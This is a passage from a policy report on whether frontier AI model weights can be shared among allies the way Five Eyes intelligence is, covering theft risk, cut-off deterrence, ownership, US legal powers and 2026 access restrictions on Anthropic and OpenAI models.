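Teixeira worked for the American military, and the Shadow Brokers' tools belonged to the NSA, so neither loss required a careless ally. Two known leaks of model weights, by contrast, came from people or organisations that had received copies, not from a break-in at the developer. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In February 2023 Meta began sending the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week they were circulating online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model.

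RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, one of which is to find an additional copy that is less well protected. It warns that attackers can use such a copy to defeat otherwise comprehensive security. It also defines five security levels, each based on the kinds of attackers it should stop.

| Security level | Attackers that a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts |
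| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND is more tentative about level 5 than the table suggests, and asks only that a developer could plausibly claim such protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes the attacker at this level as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

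The leading developers are well short of it, according to the newest assessment. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that both companies are at or just below level 3, which is enough to keep out criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government. This is probably some progress, since Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company met level 3.

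The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring because, according to RAND, most intrusions by the most capable attackers go undiscovered for years. Outsiders have also used a restricted model without stealing it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026, on the day Anthropic launched its limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, an unauthorised group reached the model through access the company had given a contractor.

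The risk of theft grows with the number of sites that hold a copy. Let *p* be the chance that someone steals the weights from one site while the model is still worth stealing. If *n* sites hold a copy and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The values of *p* below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the true figure.

| Sites with a copy | *p* = 2% | *p* = 5% | *p* = 10% |
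|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 4% | 10% | 19% |
| 5 | 10% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% | 65% |

Five sites could mean one in each Five Eyes country. When *p* is small, the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of sites, so five sites carry nearly five times the risk of one.

Real sites are not independent. If all five run the same software, a single flaw could open them all, which brings the chance of at least one theft closer to that of a single site. A thief who needs only one copy may also focus entirely on the weakest site, making that site's security matter more than the number of sites.

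The risk that an ally adds depends on how secure the owner already is. Suppose the chance of theft is 2 per cent at the owner's site and 10 per cent at the ally's. Sharing then raises the total chance from 2 per cent to 11.8 per cent, a nearly sixfold increase. If the owner's chance is 60 per cent, the same ally raises the total only to 64 per cent. Developers at level 3 may be closer to the second case when the thief is a determined state, which would not need to target an ally such as Australia or Canada to get the weights. So today an ally's copy may add little to the danger from the most capable states. If American developers reach level 4 or 5 and their allies do not, an ally's copy will add much more.

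The risk also grows with each new reader of a secret report, since any of them might leak it. But intelligence services can limit the loss by giving each reader only some of their secrets. Teixeira exposed hundreds of documents, a tiny fraction of the alliance's secrets. A developer cannot share only part of a model in this way, because a model does not work with a third of its weights missing. Each site that runs it independently needs the complete set. Unless the hardware prevents anyone from reading the file, a thief who breaks into the smallest partner's data centre gets the same model as one who breaks into the developer's.

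## Can sharing be stopped, and does the threat of stopping it still work?

An owner that loses confidence in a partner can refuse to send it the next model, just as an intelligence service can stop sending reports. For intelligence services, stopping keeps new material from a partner that would misuse it, and the threat of stopping gives every partner a reason to behave, since one that cheats may lose everything it expected to receive later. Sharing model weights seems to undermine both effects, because the partner keeps its copy after the relationship ends.

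### How intelligence partners keep one another honest

Cheating is easy in intelligence sharing. *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* (Walsh) describes how a sender can invent intelligence, exaggerate the quality of its sources, or withhold anything that might lead the recipient to a decision the sender doesn't want. The recipient can deliberately pass the intelligence to a third country, or lose it to a spy in its own ranks. The other side often cannot tell, because services hide their sources even from other agencies of their own government. A partner can also mislead unintentionally. *The Social Ties that Bind* (Tuinier, Brocades Zaalberg and Rietjens, 2022) gives the example of a fabricated account of Iraqi biological weapons, which reached American decision-makers through the German services between 2000 and 2002.

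An intelligence service cannot easily complain about a dishonest partner because, as Walsh points out, a public accusation would reveal details of the intelligence the two had agreed to share. Services also cannot settle their accounts in money each time, so one often helps now in the hope of a favour later. *Barter Relationships* (Prendergast and Stole, 2000) models the same problem in Russia, among people who traded goods without money. In the model, the threat of ending the relationship restrained cheating, but only if the partners dealt with each other often.

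Intelligence services continually send each other small reports, so a partner that betrays the sender's trust over one report gains little and risks losing the rest. Sharing in small pieces also lets the sender respond in proportion, by leaving out one subject or sending vaguer summaries for a while. Tuinier and colleagues recommend a "somewhat forgiving" version of tit-for-tat, in which a service answers bad behaviour in kind but lets some lapses pass, because the partner may have made a mistake.

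A partner with its own sources loses less when sharing stops. According to Byman, Australia concentrated during the Second World War on analysing the pattern of Japanese radio traffic and left tasks such as code-breaking to the Americans. When the United States temporarily pulled back from the Pacific after the war, Australia had little capacity to do those tasks itself. Even the strongest partner has reason to worry about relying on others. Sims (2006), in *Foreign Intelligence Liaison*, urged the United States to balance its dependence on foreign services by investing in its own satellites and human sources.

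Walsh doubts that the threat to stop sharing is enough when cheating is so hard to detect. In his account, the stronger state also supervises the weaker one. After the Second World War, the United States financed the Gehlen Organization, the forerunner of West Germany's foreign intelligence service. The CIA placed its own people in every department, received all the reports and insisted on knowing who worked there. Britain accepted a milder arrangement in which American staff worked at British sites, with direct access to most of the raw signals intelligence. The United States also paid most of the cost of joint collection, so it could withdraw money as well as reports.

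Tuinier and colleagues think this account gives too much credit to control, which is expensive and never complete, and too little to trust. They cite a case from 2013, when it emerged that Britain's GCHQ had broken into the network of Belgacom, a Belgian telephone company. The Belgian committee that oversees intelligence concluded that trust had suffered, but one of Belgium's intelligence services argued that isolation was the wrong response and that cooperation had to continue. A purely calculating partner might have done the same, though, if it needed British intelligence badly enough.

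### What happened when sharing stopped

The longest interruption to sharing within Five Eyes began in 1985. New Zealand's Labour government under David Lange, elected in July 1984, had banned nuclear-powered ships and any ship that would not confirm it carried no nuclear weapons. The US Navy never confirmed or denied whether a ship carried them, so when New Zealand turned away the destroyer USS Buchanan, it in effect closed its ports to the whole American fleet. Cronic finds in *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985* that Washington attached little military value to New Zealand but feared that more useful allies would copy it. The United States stopped joint naval exercises and restricted the intelligence it shared with New Zealand. In August 1986 it also suspended its treaty obligation to defend New Zealand "pending adequate corrective measures", according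 to a statement quoted in the newspaper report *U.S. suspends treaty tie*.

The intelligence cut-off was only partial. *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War* (Filer, 2019) reports that the NSA asked the other members of the five-country arrangement to remove American material from whatever they sent to Wellington. But the NSA's director, Lincoln Faurer, argued strongly against damaging the arrangement. Historians disagree about how much intelligence still got through, and *The Phantom Eye* (Battersby and Ball, 2023) compares their accounts. In one, American intelligence "virtually ceased". In another, the British and Australian agencies did their best to get round the ban by supplying their own signals intelligence. In a third, Australian agencies put the New Zealand and American liaison officers in separate sections and marked documents "four eyes only". New Zealand has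 kept most of its intelligence archives closed, so the question can't be settled.

New Zealand has kept the ban in force. It gave its signals intelligence agency more money and staff, and in 1989 it opened a satellite interception station at Waihopai, which Filer notes was partly meant to make it less dependent on other countries. Battersby and Ball date the full return of sharing to 2006, while a leaked American embassy cable gives 29 August 2009, according to RNZ's *US-NZ intelligence links fully restored last year* (2010). By either date, the United States had restricted sharing with a close ally for more than twenty years without getting what it asked for. The restrictions may have deterred other allies, since Australia kept its ports open, but Australia might have done so anyway.

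Pressure on Ukraine worked much faster. On 28 February 2025 President Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled in front of cameras at the White House. Within days Washington halted weapons deliveries, and on 5 March the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed that the United States had paused intelligence sharing too. The US government also suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images it had been providing. On 11 March, after talks in Jeddah, Ukraine said it was ready to accept an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States agreed to lift the pause immediately. Ukraine was at war and needed a constant supply of new warnings and targets, because old ones became useless within hours. It also needed the weapons, so nobody can say how much the intelligence pause achieved alone.

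Later that year Britain reportedly stopped sharing some intelligence with the United States. For years this intelligence had helped locate boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean, so that the US Coast Guard could stop them and arrest the crews. In September 2025 the US military began destroying such boats instead. *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025) reported on 11 November that Britain had withheld the intelligence for more than a month because its officials considered the strikes illegal. The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, called the report false, but Downing Street did not deny it, according to Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes*.

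Britain's reported pause in intelligence sharing covered only suspected smuggling boats, and it did not end the strikes. Bertrand gave the death toll as 76, and Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* soon put it at 83. But Britain also had a legal reason to stop. The article argues that a state breaks international law if it knowingly supplies intelligence for unlawful killings. Canada responded more narrowly and kept working with the US Coast Guard, on condition that nobody used its intelligence for the strikes. Colombia's president went further and ordered communications with US security agencies suspended for as long as the attacks continued, according to a letter from two members of Congress that quotes the order (Himes and Castro, 2025).

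If Britain had supplied a model that could pick out smugglers' boats from radar and shipping data, a pause would have achieved much less. The American forces could have kept running the model on their own data, and Britain could only have refused them a better version. For a supplier that wants no part in its partner's actions, being unable to stop the partner from using the model is a more serious loss than any weakening of the threat to stop sharing.

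None of these three cut-offs punished a leak. New Zealand had changed its defence policy, Ukraine had resisted American diplomacy, and Britain objected to what the United States was doing at sea. Leaks have usually led to much milder responses. Walsh notes that when Soviet spies were discovered in the British civil service and scientific establishment in the early 1950s, American officials concluded that their own government had suffered about as badly, and sharing continued. There is therefore little historical evidence that fear of a cut-off keeps partners careful, though this doesn't prove that the fear has no effect, because a threat that works does not have to be carried out.

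### How much an old model softens a cut-off

A simple model of repeated exchange can illustrate how much difference a lasting copy makes. The numbers are invented and are not estimates.

Suppose that a partner gains *b* in every period while sharing continues. It values a gain in the next period at a fraction δ of the same gain now, a gain two periods away at δ², and so on. If it behaves, its future gains are worth:

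*b*(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = *b*δ/(1 − δ)

If it cheats, the owner sends nothing more. The partner still has the last model it received, but in each period that model is worth only a fraction ρ of what it was worth in the period before. What the partner keeps is therefore worth *b*δρ/(1 − δρ), and the loss from being cut off is the difference:

*b*[δ/(1 − δ) − δρ/(1 − δρ)]

With *b* = 10 and δ = 0.9, the future gains from sharing are worth 90. The table shows how much of that a cheater would lose.

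| ρ, the share of value kept each period | Value of the old copy after the cut-off | Loss from the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a report that expires at once) | 0 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 82 |
| 0.9 | 43 | 47 |
| 0.99 | 82 | 8 |
| 1 (a copy that never falls behind) | 90 | 0 |

A calculating partner cheats if it would gain more than it would lose. If someone offered it a reward worth 60 for a copy of the weights, the threat of a cut-off would deter it only if ρ was below about 0.83. Durable weights weaken that threat, as the sceptics suspect.

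But a copy loses value as better models appear, so ρ depends on the pace of progress. If progress stopped, ρ would be 1 and the threat would be empty, because the partner would already have the best model the owner could offer. If each new model is much better than the last, an old copy soon falls behind and the partner has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the owner. At the measured lags, free models catch up with a copy of a new model within months.

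The sceptics' claim that weights last is therefore in tension with another common claim, that the frontier moves fast. If allies urgently need access because last year's models are already inadequate, then an ally with last year's model does have something to lose if it is cut off from newer ones.

The threat of a cut-off is strongest when the owner keeps improving its models and nobody else can keep up. Fast improvement in the owner's new models lowers ρ, which strengthens the threat. If free models catch up quickly, ρ also falls, but so does *b*, because the partner gains less from sharing. If *b* drops from 10 to 4, the partner loses only 36 from a cut-off, even when its old copy becomes worthless at once. That is less than the 47 it would lose if it had a durable copy of a model that is far ahead.

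The threat is also stronger against a patient partner. With ρ at 0.9, a cut-off destroys 53 per cent of the partner's future gains if δ is 0.9, but 92 per cent if δ is 0.99. This is because the old copy provides most of its value in the early periods, while sharing would have continued long afterwards. The threat may therefore have less effect on a minister who expects to leave office next year than on a government that expects to need frontier models for decades.

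### When the threat fails

The calculation assumes that new models will keep arriving as long as the partner does not cheat. Suppose instead that each period carries a one-in-five chance that the owner stops sharing for good, for reasons unrelated to the partner's conduct. The loss from cheating then falls from 90 to about 26 for a report that expires at once, and from 47 to about 14 for a model with ρ = 0.9. On these numbers, an unreliable supplier of reports that expire at once has less leverage over its partners than a reliable supplier of durable models (about 26 against 47).

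This is a practical problem for the United States. *5 Myths About the Five Eyes* (Vucetic and Ben Jaffel, 2026) reports that Canada was threatened with removal from the alliance in 2025 because it would not accept President Trump's tariffs. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 also cut off users who had done nothing wrong. A partner that might lose access however well it behaves has less reason to behave and more reason to build something of its own, as New Zealand did at Waihopai. South Korea has also been trying to develop its own collection systems. A 2016 study cited by Byman found that it relied on the United States for 85 per cent of its signals and image intelligence on North Korea. Each alternative a partner builds reduces *b*, which weakens the next threat.

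Vucetic and Ben Jaffel also report that day-to-day cooperation has continued, which they attribute largely to trust between professionals. Their account fits the events of 1985, when the head of the NSA defended New Zealand's place in Five Eyes. It suggests that this trust is important to Five Eyes and that the calculation leaves it out. It is less clear that the same trust would extend to frontier models, because the engineers who build and run them have no comparable history of working together across the five countries.

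Partners must also believe that the owner would carry out its threat to stop sharing. In intelligence sharing, a cut-off hurts both sides. Walsh explains that partners who specialise come to rely on each other's work, so each would lose coverage it could not quickly replace. An owner that shares a model and receives no model in return would lose less by stopping, perhaps some payment and goodwill. This makes its threat more believable, but it also gives the owner less reason to hesitate before cutting off a partner over an unrelated quarrel.

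A threat to punish cheating has little force if the cheat expects to escape notice. If the owner would discover only half of all breaches, the expected loss in the example falls from 47 to about 24. An owner would soon hear about a model that appeared on a public website, but if several partners held identical copies, the leaked file would not show which of them had lost it. Quiet misuse inside a partner's own data centre would be even harder to discover. Walsh's remedy is supervision, which here could mean stationing the owner's engineers at the partner's site. Allies might resent this, as in West Germany, where the CIA's demand for the names of Gehlen's staff caused particular friction.

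The other partners can undermine a cut-off as well. In the 1980s Britain and Australia could soften the American ban on New Zealand by sending some of their own intelligence, but they could not replace everything the NSA collected. If they had held the weights of an American model, either could have given New Zealand a complete copy in an afternoon. An owner can therefore exclude one partner only if every other partner that holds the weights cooperates.

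A believable threat can deter a partner from cheating and can make a careful partner spend more on security, but it cannot stop a skilled thief. Intelligence services can forgive a lapse that loses them a few reports or a source, but a single theft of weights exposes the whole model. If the owner loses 1,000 from the theft, on the scale used above, taking 47 from the partner afterwards recovers none of it.

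If the loss of a model would do great harm, its owner has to judge the partner's security before sending the weights. The owner could share an older model first and watch how well the partner protects it. This would reveal carelessness, but a partner that planned to cheat could protect the older model and wait to cheat until it received a more valuable one.

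## Who owns a frontier model, and who can decide to share it?

A government can promise to share something, or threaten to stop, only if it controls the supply. The founders of the intelligence alliance controlled theirs. *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), a draft of 1 November 1945 that the NSA has since released, names two parties. The Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board represented the US State, War and Navy Departments, and the London Signal Intelligence Board represented the Foreign Office, the Admiralty, the War Office and the Air Ministry. Each board also represented any other communications intelligence authority on its own side. Neither could make arrangements with the other side's agencies except through the other board or with its approval.

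The intercepts and translations that the two boards promised to exchange were produced by people who took orders from their governments. No shareholder had a claim on them, so the American board could send London a decrypted telegram if asked.

An American president who promised Britain the weights of Claude or GPT would be promising the property of Anthropic or OpenAI. These companies have investors who expect a return, customers who pay for access and trade secrets to protect. The president would have to persuade the company, pay it or compel it. A company that wanted to give Britain its weights would still need the government not to forbid it. Sharing a model therefore requires the consent of both the company and the government on the American side, while sharing an intercept required only the government's.

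### What Washington can forbid and what it can demand

The Commerce Department runs most American export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau normally publishes lists of items that need a licence, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The bureau had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

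Export law fits model weights better than a hosted model's answers. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" because they are the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the Bureau of Industry and Security has traditionally looked for the release of an artifact, such as source code, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

The essay argues that the risk of distillation should not make access to a model a controlled release, though Commerce could claim that it does. It compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a machine runs. An engineer can do this with enough work, yet the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States leaves out object code. The House of Representatives evidently doubted that existing law was enough, since in January 2026 it passed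 a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

The US government's clearest authority is thus over the transfer of weights, although no standing rule now lists them. The Biden administration wrote one, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The Commerce Department could still block a company from sending its weights to Australia, for example, by issuing a letter the same day.

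An export licence allows a company to export something but doesn't oblige it to. If the company is unwilling, a government that wants to supply an ally needs other tools.

The simplest option is for the government to buy the right to share. US defence procurement rules tie the government's rights to who paid for development. If the government and a contractor split the cost, the government usually gets "government purpose rights", which let it pass the technology to foreign governments but not exploit it commercially. If the contractor paid for everything, the government's rights are much narrower, and for commercial software it normally gets only the licence the seller offers to other customers.

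Private investors paid for today's frontier models. Private investment in American AI companies reached nearly $286 billion in 2025, according to Chicago Policy Review. The Pentagon has awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google contracts worth up to $200 million each, together at most 0.3 per cent of that sum. Paying to use a model does not by itself entitle the Pentagon to give Australia a copy. If Congress paid for part of a future model's training, as it might under Belfield's proposed partnership, officials could include the right to share the model in the contract.

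The US government can also punish a company by refusing to buy from it. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the two disagreed over the use of the company's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that a company with this label has little leverage to refuse the government's next request. But Anthropic took the government to court, which suggests that a large developer can survive without the Pentagon's business.

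To compel a company, the government would probably use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them before other orders. The Act's definition of national defence includes military assistance to foreign nations, so it does not rule out an order that benefits an ally.

Unless Commerce directs otherwise, the regulations under the Act let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, or for one it makes only for its own use and hasn't supplied to anyone for two years. A developer whose weights have never left its own servers could reject an order on that basis. OpenAI would find this harder because it delivered the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in May 2025, though it could argue that a newer model is a different item.

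The Constitution also limits the government's power to force a developer to hand over weights. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about a chemical company's test data, the Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation when it takes them. But the Court would not let Monsanto block the disclosure in advance, since the company could sue for payment afterwards. With clear authority from Congress, the government could probably take weights if it paid for them. Nobody knows what a court would consider a fair price, because the leading closed developers do not sell their weights.

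Officials who see a model's secrets for some other purpose cannot pass them to an ally on their own initiative, because it is a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority.

### June to October 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the NSA would use secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and could choose those partners together with officials. The order required protection for the developers' intellectual property and stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

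Ten days later the government compelled Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models. According to DW, the company had released both on 9 June, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that barred all foreign nationals from both models. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. It could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

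Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The regulation he cited deals with such users in a defined set of countries, but his order applied to foreigners everywhere, with no exemption for Five Eyes. The ban therefore covered a British engineer working at Anthropic on a temporary visa as well as a Russian intelligence officer.

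The two sides disagreed about the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said a demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, until recently the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Nobody outside the dispute had to weigh these claims before the ban took effect. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

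At the G7 summit in Evian, which opened on 15 June, allied governments talked, mainly with Lutnick, about a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* quotes a diplomatic source who said that these partners could be countries or companies. Before the ban, Anthropic had given selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, access to Mythos so that they could look for flaws in their own systems. The allies were now asking the US government to restore a kind of sharing that a company had arranged by itself. RUSI found that nothing conclusive came out of the leaders' meeting with the AI companies.

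The US government relaxed the ban for Americans first. By 27 June it had allowed more than 100 "trusted" US companies and institutions to use Mythos 5, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely, 18 days after imposing them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 with new filters that blocked more hacking tasks, and planned to give the government access to models and safeguards before release. Some routine coding requests would temporarily go to an older model. The government had influenced what Anthropic sold to customers around the world without owning any part of the company.

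During the same weeks, officials restricted an OpenAI model without issuing an order. They asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch. On 26 June OpenAI announced a limited preview for partners whose names it had shared with the government, around 20 organisations according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI agreed to the request but objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default", according to DW.

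The wider release followed on 9 July. When reporters described this as a green light from the government, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted", and added that companies alone decided when to release their models (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The official described the executive order correctly, but OpenAI had held back its best model for 13 days because officials asked it to, and it had just seen what could happen to a company that disagreed with them.

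The next request came in September, when the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays Politico's report of 24 September. Leading developers had let the institute test models before release under voluntary arrangements. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, offering the model only to a set of American organisations. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted American systems secured first, "because they're American companies".

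By 11 October the White House had reversed its position. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that the institute had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Butcher writes that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing, whereas Politico described a request. If Politico was right, Anthropic could lawfully have refused. Either way, the British testers lost access for a time, which added to allied doubts about relying on American suppliers.

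### Why a ban is easier than a transfer

In each of these episodes, the US government blocked someone's access to a model rather than making a company give one to an ally. So although the June ban is good evidence that Washington can interrupt sharing, it does little to show that Washington could carry out a promise to transfer weights.

Anthropic only had to switch off two services to obey the ban. Giving GCHQ its own copy of a model would require Anthropic to supply weights, software and engineers, and to do so again for every new model. A company that didn't want to help could do this work slowly and badly.

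A legal challenge would also be more useful against a transfer than against the ban. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the ban on 23 June, eleven days after it took effect and a week before it ended. An owner that opposed a transfer would go to court before the weights left, since nobody can recall them afterwards. The *Monsanto* ruling suggests the owner might eventually lose. But on Epoch AI's figures, free models catch up in about four months, so even an unsuccessful lawsuit could delay the transfer long enough for the ally to lose most of the benefit it hoped for.

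The policy group R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, because officials enforce the controls by tracking goods. The June ban had a chokepoint in the servers that Anthropic used, and both models were off by midnight. Lutnick's letter would not have switched off copies running in British or Australian data centres.

The US government could promise not to block an ally's access, and it could keep that promise without a company's help. The two governments could agree on when the US would restrict access and how much warning it would give. Chicago Policy Review recommends such a framework, with protection against abrupt withdrawal, in return for common security standards and limits on passing access to others. The ally would still have to buy access from the company. The agreement would be more reliable as a law than as a letter from a Commerce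 Secretary, who could withdraw it as quickly as Lutnick imposed the June ban.

### What an owner would want in return

Private ownership makes it easier to share hosted access. An intelligence agency earns nothing when a foreign ministry reads its reports, but an AI company earns money from every customer and has large costs to recover. RAND cited training costs of less than $200 million each for models from 2023. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2024 that models then in training cost about $1 billion. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion. At that rate, its Pentagon contract is worth at most about 1 per cent of one year's sales. Such a company wants foreign customers. In June Anthropic was trying to restore service to foreigners, but its own government was blocking it.

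The same interest gives companies a strong reason to keep their weights. A customer with a copy no longer has to pay for access, and if the copy leaks, other customers can stop paying too. A simple calculation shows how these losses compare. Suppose that a model earns a profit of *m* per month worldwide, of which *g* comes from the allied government that wants a copy, and that it has *T* months of lead left. The transfer adds a chance *q* of an immediate leak, and a leak would destroy a fraction *f* of the profit. The least the company should accept is then:

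*gT* + *qfmT*

With invented figures of *m* = $500 million, *g* = $5 million, *T* = 4 months, *q* = 5 per cent and *f* = one half, the company loses $20 million in payments from the ally and an expected $50 million from the risk of a leak, so the minimum price is $70 million. If the ally improves its security enough to halve the chance of a leak, the minimum price falls to $45 million.

On these figures, a rich ally could afford the weights. But the formula leaves out some of the company's worries. A competitor that obtained the weights could study how the company designed the model, and this knowledge would still be useful after the four months. Other governments would ask for the same terms. The formula also leaves out the harm a leak would do to everyone else. If thieves used the model to attack hospitals, the company would bear only a small part of the damage, so a price that satisfied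 its shareholders could still be far too low for the public. The state should therefore keep its veto even when the owner is willing to sell.

Intelligence partners rarely face this problem, because they usually trade intelligence for intelligence. Britain sends the NSA intercepts and receives intercepts back, so the agency that gives something up is also the one that benefits. With a frontier model, the company and the government may each want something different in return. Cheap Canadian electricity would help a developer that needs data centres. A Dutch promise to limit sales of chip-making machines to China would help the US government, but the developer's investors would get nothing from it directly, so Washington would have to compensate the company itself.

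Allies can also bargain with other assets. Chicago Policy Review points to the Gulf states' capital and energy, but warns that the more the United States depends on a foreign supplier, the harder it will try to replace that supplier with a domestic one. The European Union has some legal power over developers that sell in its market. RUSI notes that the EU's AI Act lets its AI Office require access to general-purpose models for evaluation. Developers are wary of giving the office access because it also regulates them. The power to inspect a model sold in Europe also falls far short of permission to use its weights for European intelligence work.

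Some allies also sponsor possible competitors, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. RUSI reports that a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans to design a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. An American developer that gave its weights to the British government would want to be sure that the weights did not help this project.

### The commercial clause of 1945

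The founders of the intelligence alliance foresaw a version of this worry. In the November 1945 draft of their agreement, the two boards promised not to pass intelligence to anyone, inside or outside government, who would exploit it commercially, unless the other side was notified and agreed in each case. An October 1956 redraft, in the file released as NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), contains almost the same clause. The 1956 negotiators wanted to change the agreement as little as possible, so the clause was evidently a settled part of it.

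The negotiators discussed economic intelligence at a meeting on 15 October 1945, according to minutes published by the document archive The Black Vault. One participant understood that British code-breaking might go further into economic matters than the American military services could. Sir Edward Travis, who ran the British side, replied that any British work on commercial targets would be part of a broader effort.

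The clause shows that the partners could share material with commercial value by agreeing on who might profit from it. An agreement on AI could include a similar clause, for example one barring an ally from using shared weights to help a local developer, but it would be much harder to obey. The code-breakers obtained commercially useful information as a by-product of reading foreign messages, and a government could obey the clause simply by keeping its reports away from companies. A frontier model is itself a commercial product, and an allied government would probably need private contractors to run it. If one of those contractors also built models, the owner would have to worry about distillation.

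### Private firms inside the intelligence alliance

Defenders of the Five Eyes comparison can point out that intelligence agencies have long depended on companies that own cables, satellites and equipment, and that governments have persuaded, paid and compelled those companies to cooperate.

Under a programme called SHAMROCK, the American government persuaded Western Union, RCA Global and ITT World Communications to give military code-breakers, and later the NSA, copies of international telegrams from 1945 to 1975. The companies' executives feared that this was illegal. In 1947 the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, assured them that they would not face prosecution while that administration was in office. The government has also paid companies. In 2013 the Washington Post reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA expected to spend $278 million that year on access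 to companies' networks.

Governments have also used the law to make companies hand over communications. Britain's Official Secrets Act of 1920 let a minister order cable companies to produce telegrams. In 2008 Yahoo was fighting in a secret court against a demand for its users' communications. The US government threatened it with a fine of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo gave in.

These cases show that private ownership need not stop an intelligence alliance. But the companies handed over other people's messages. Western Union could give the NSA a copy of a telegram and still sell the same service to the same customers, and the NSA could send a translation to GCHQ without asking Western Union. The telegraph companies risked a scandal but not a new competitor. An AI developer that handed over its weights would be giving away the main thing it sells access to.

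Equipment is a closer parallel, because a supplier's designs are valuable in themselves. The 1956 redraft allowed one agency to give, lend, sell or rent a device to the other. The second agency might have to pay royalties on the technology even if the first had the right to use it royalty-free. A private owner could therefore keep its rights when governments at the centre of the alliance shared its invention. GCHQ's contracts make similar allowances. The Intercept's *GCHQ-Endace contract terms March 2011* (2011) contains the agency's terms for Endace, a New Zealand maker of equipment that records network traffic, including sections on intellectual property and official secrets.

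The closest parallel is commercial satellite imagery. Maxar, an American company, owns satellites and sells the images they take. The US government buys these images on terms that let it share them with allies, and it had given Ukraine accounts on a system that supplied them. When the government suspended those accounts in March 2025, Maxar said that this was the government's decision and that each customer chose how to share the images it had bought. The government could supply an ally with images, or stop, while Maxar still owned the satellites.

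A government could buy AI on the same terms. An American agency could pay for enough hosted access to cover its own analysts and those of four allies, under a contract that lets it share that access. The developer would gain a large customer and keep its weights. The allies would get the model's answers, as Ukraine got pictures, and the US government could suspend their accounts just as quickly.

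## Do allies see a common threat, as they did in the Cold War?

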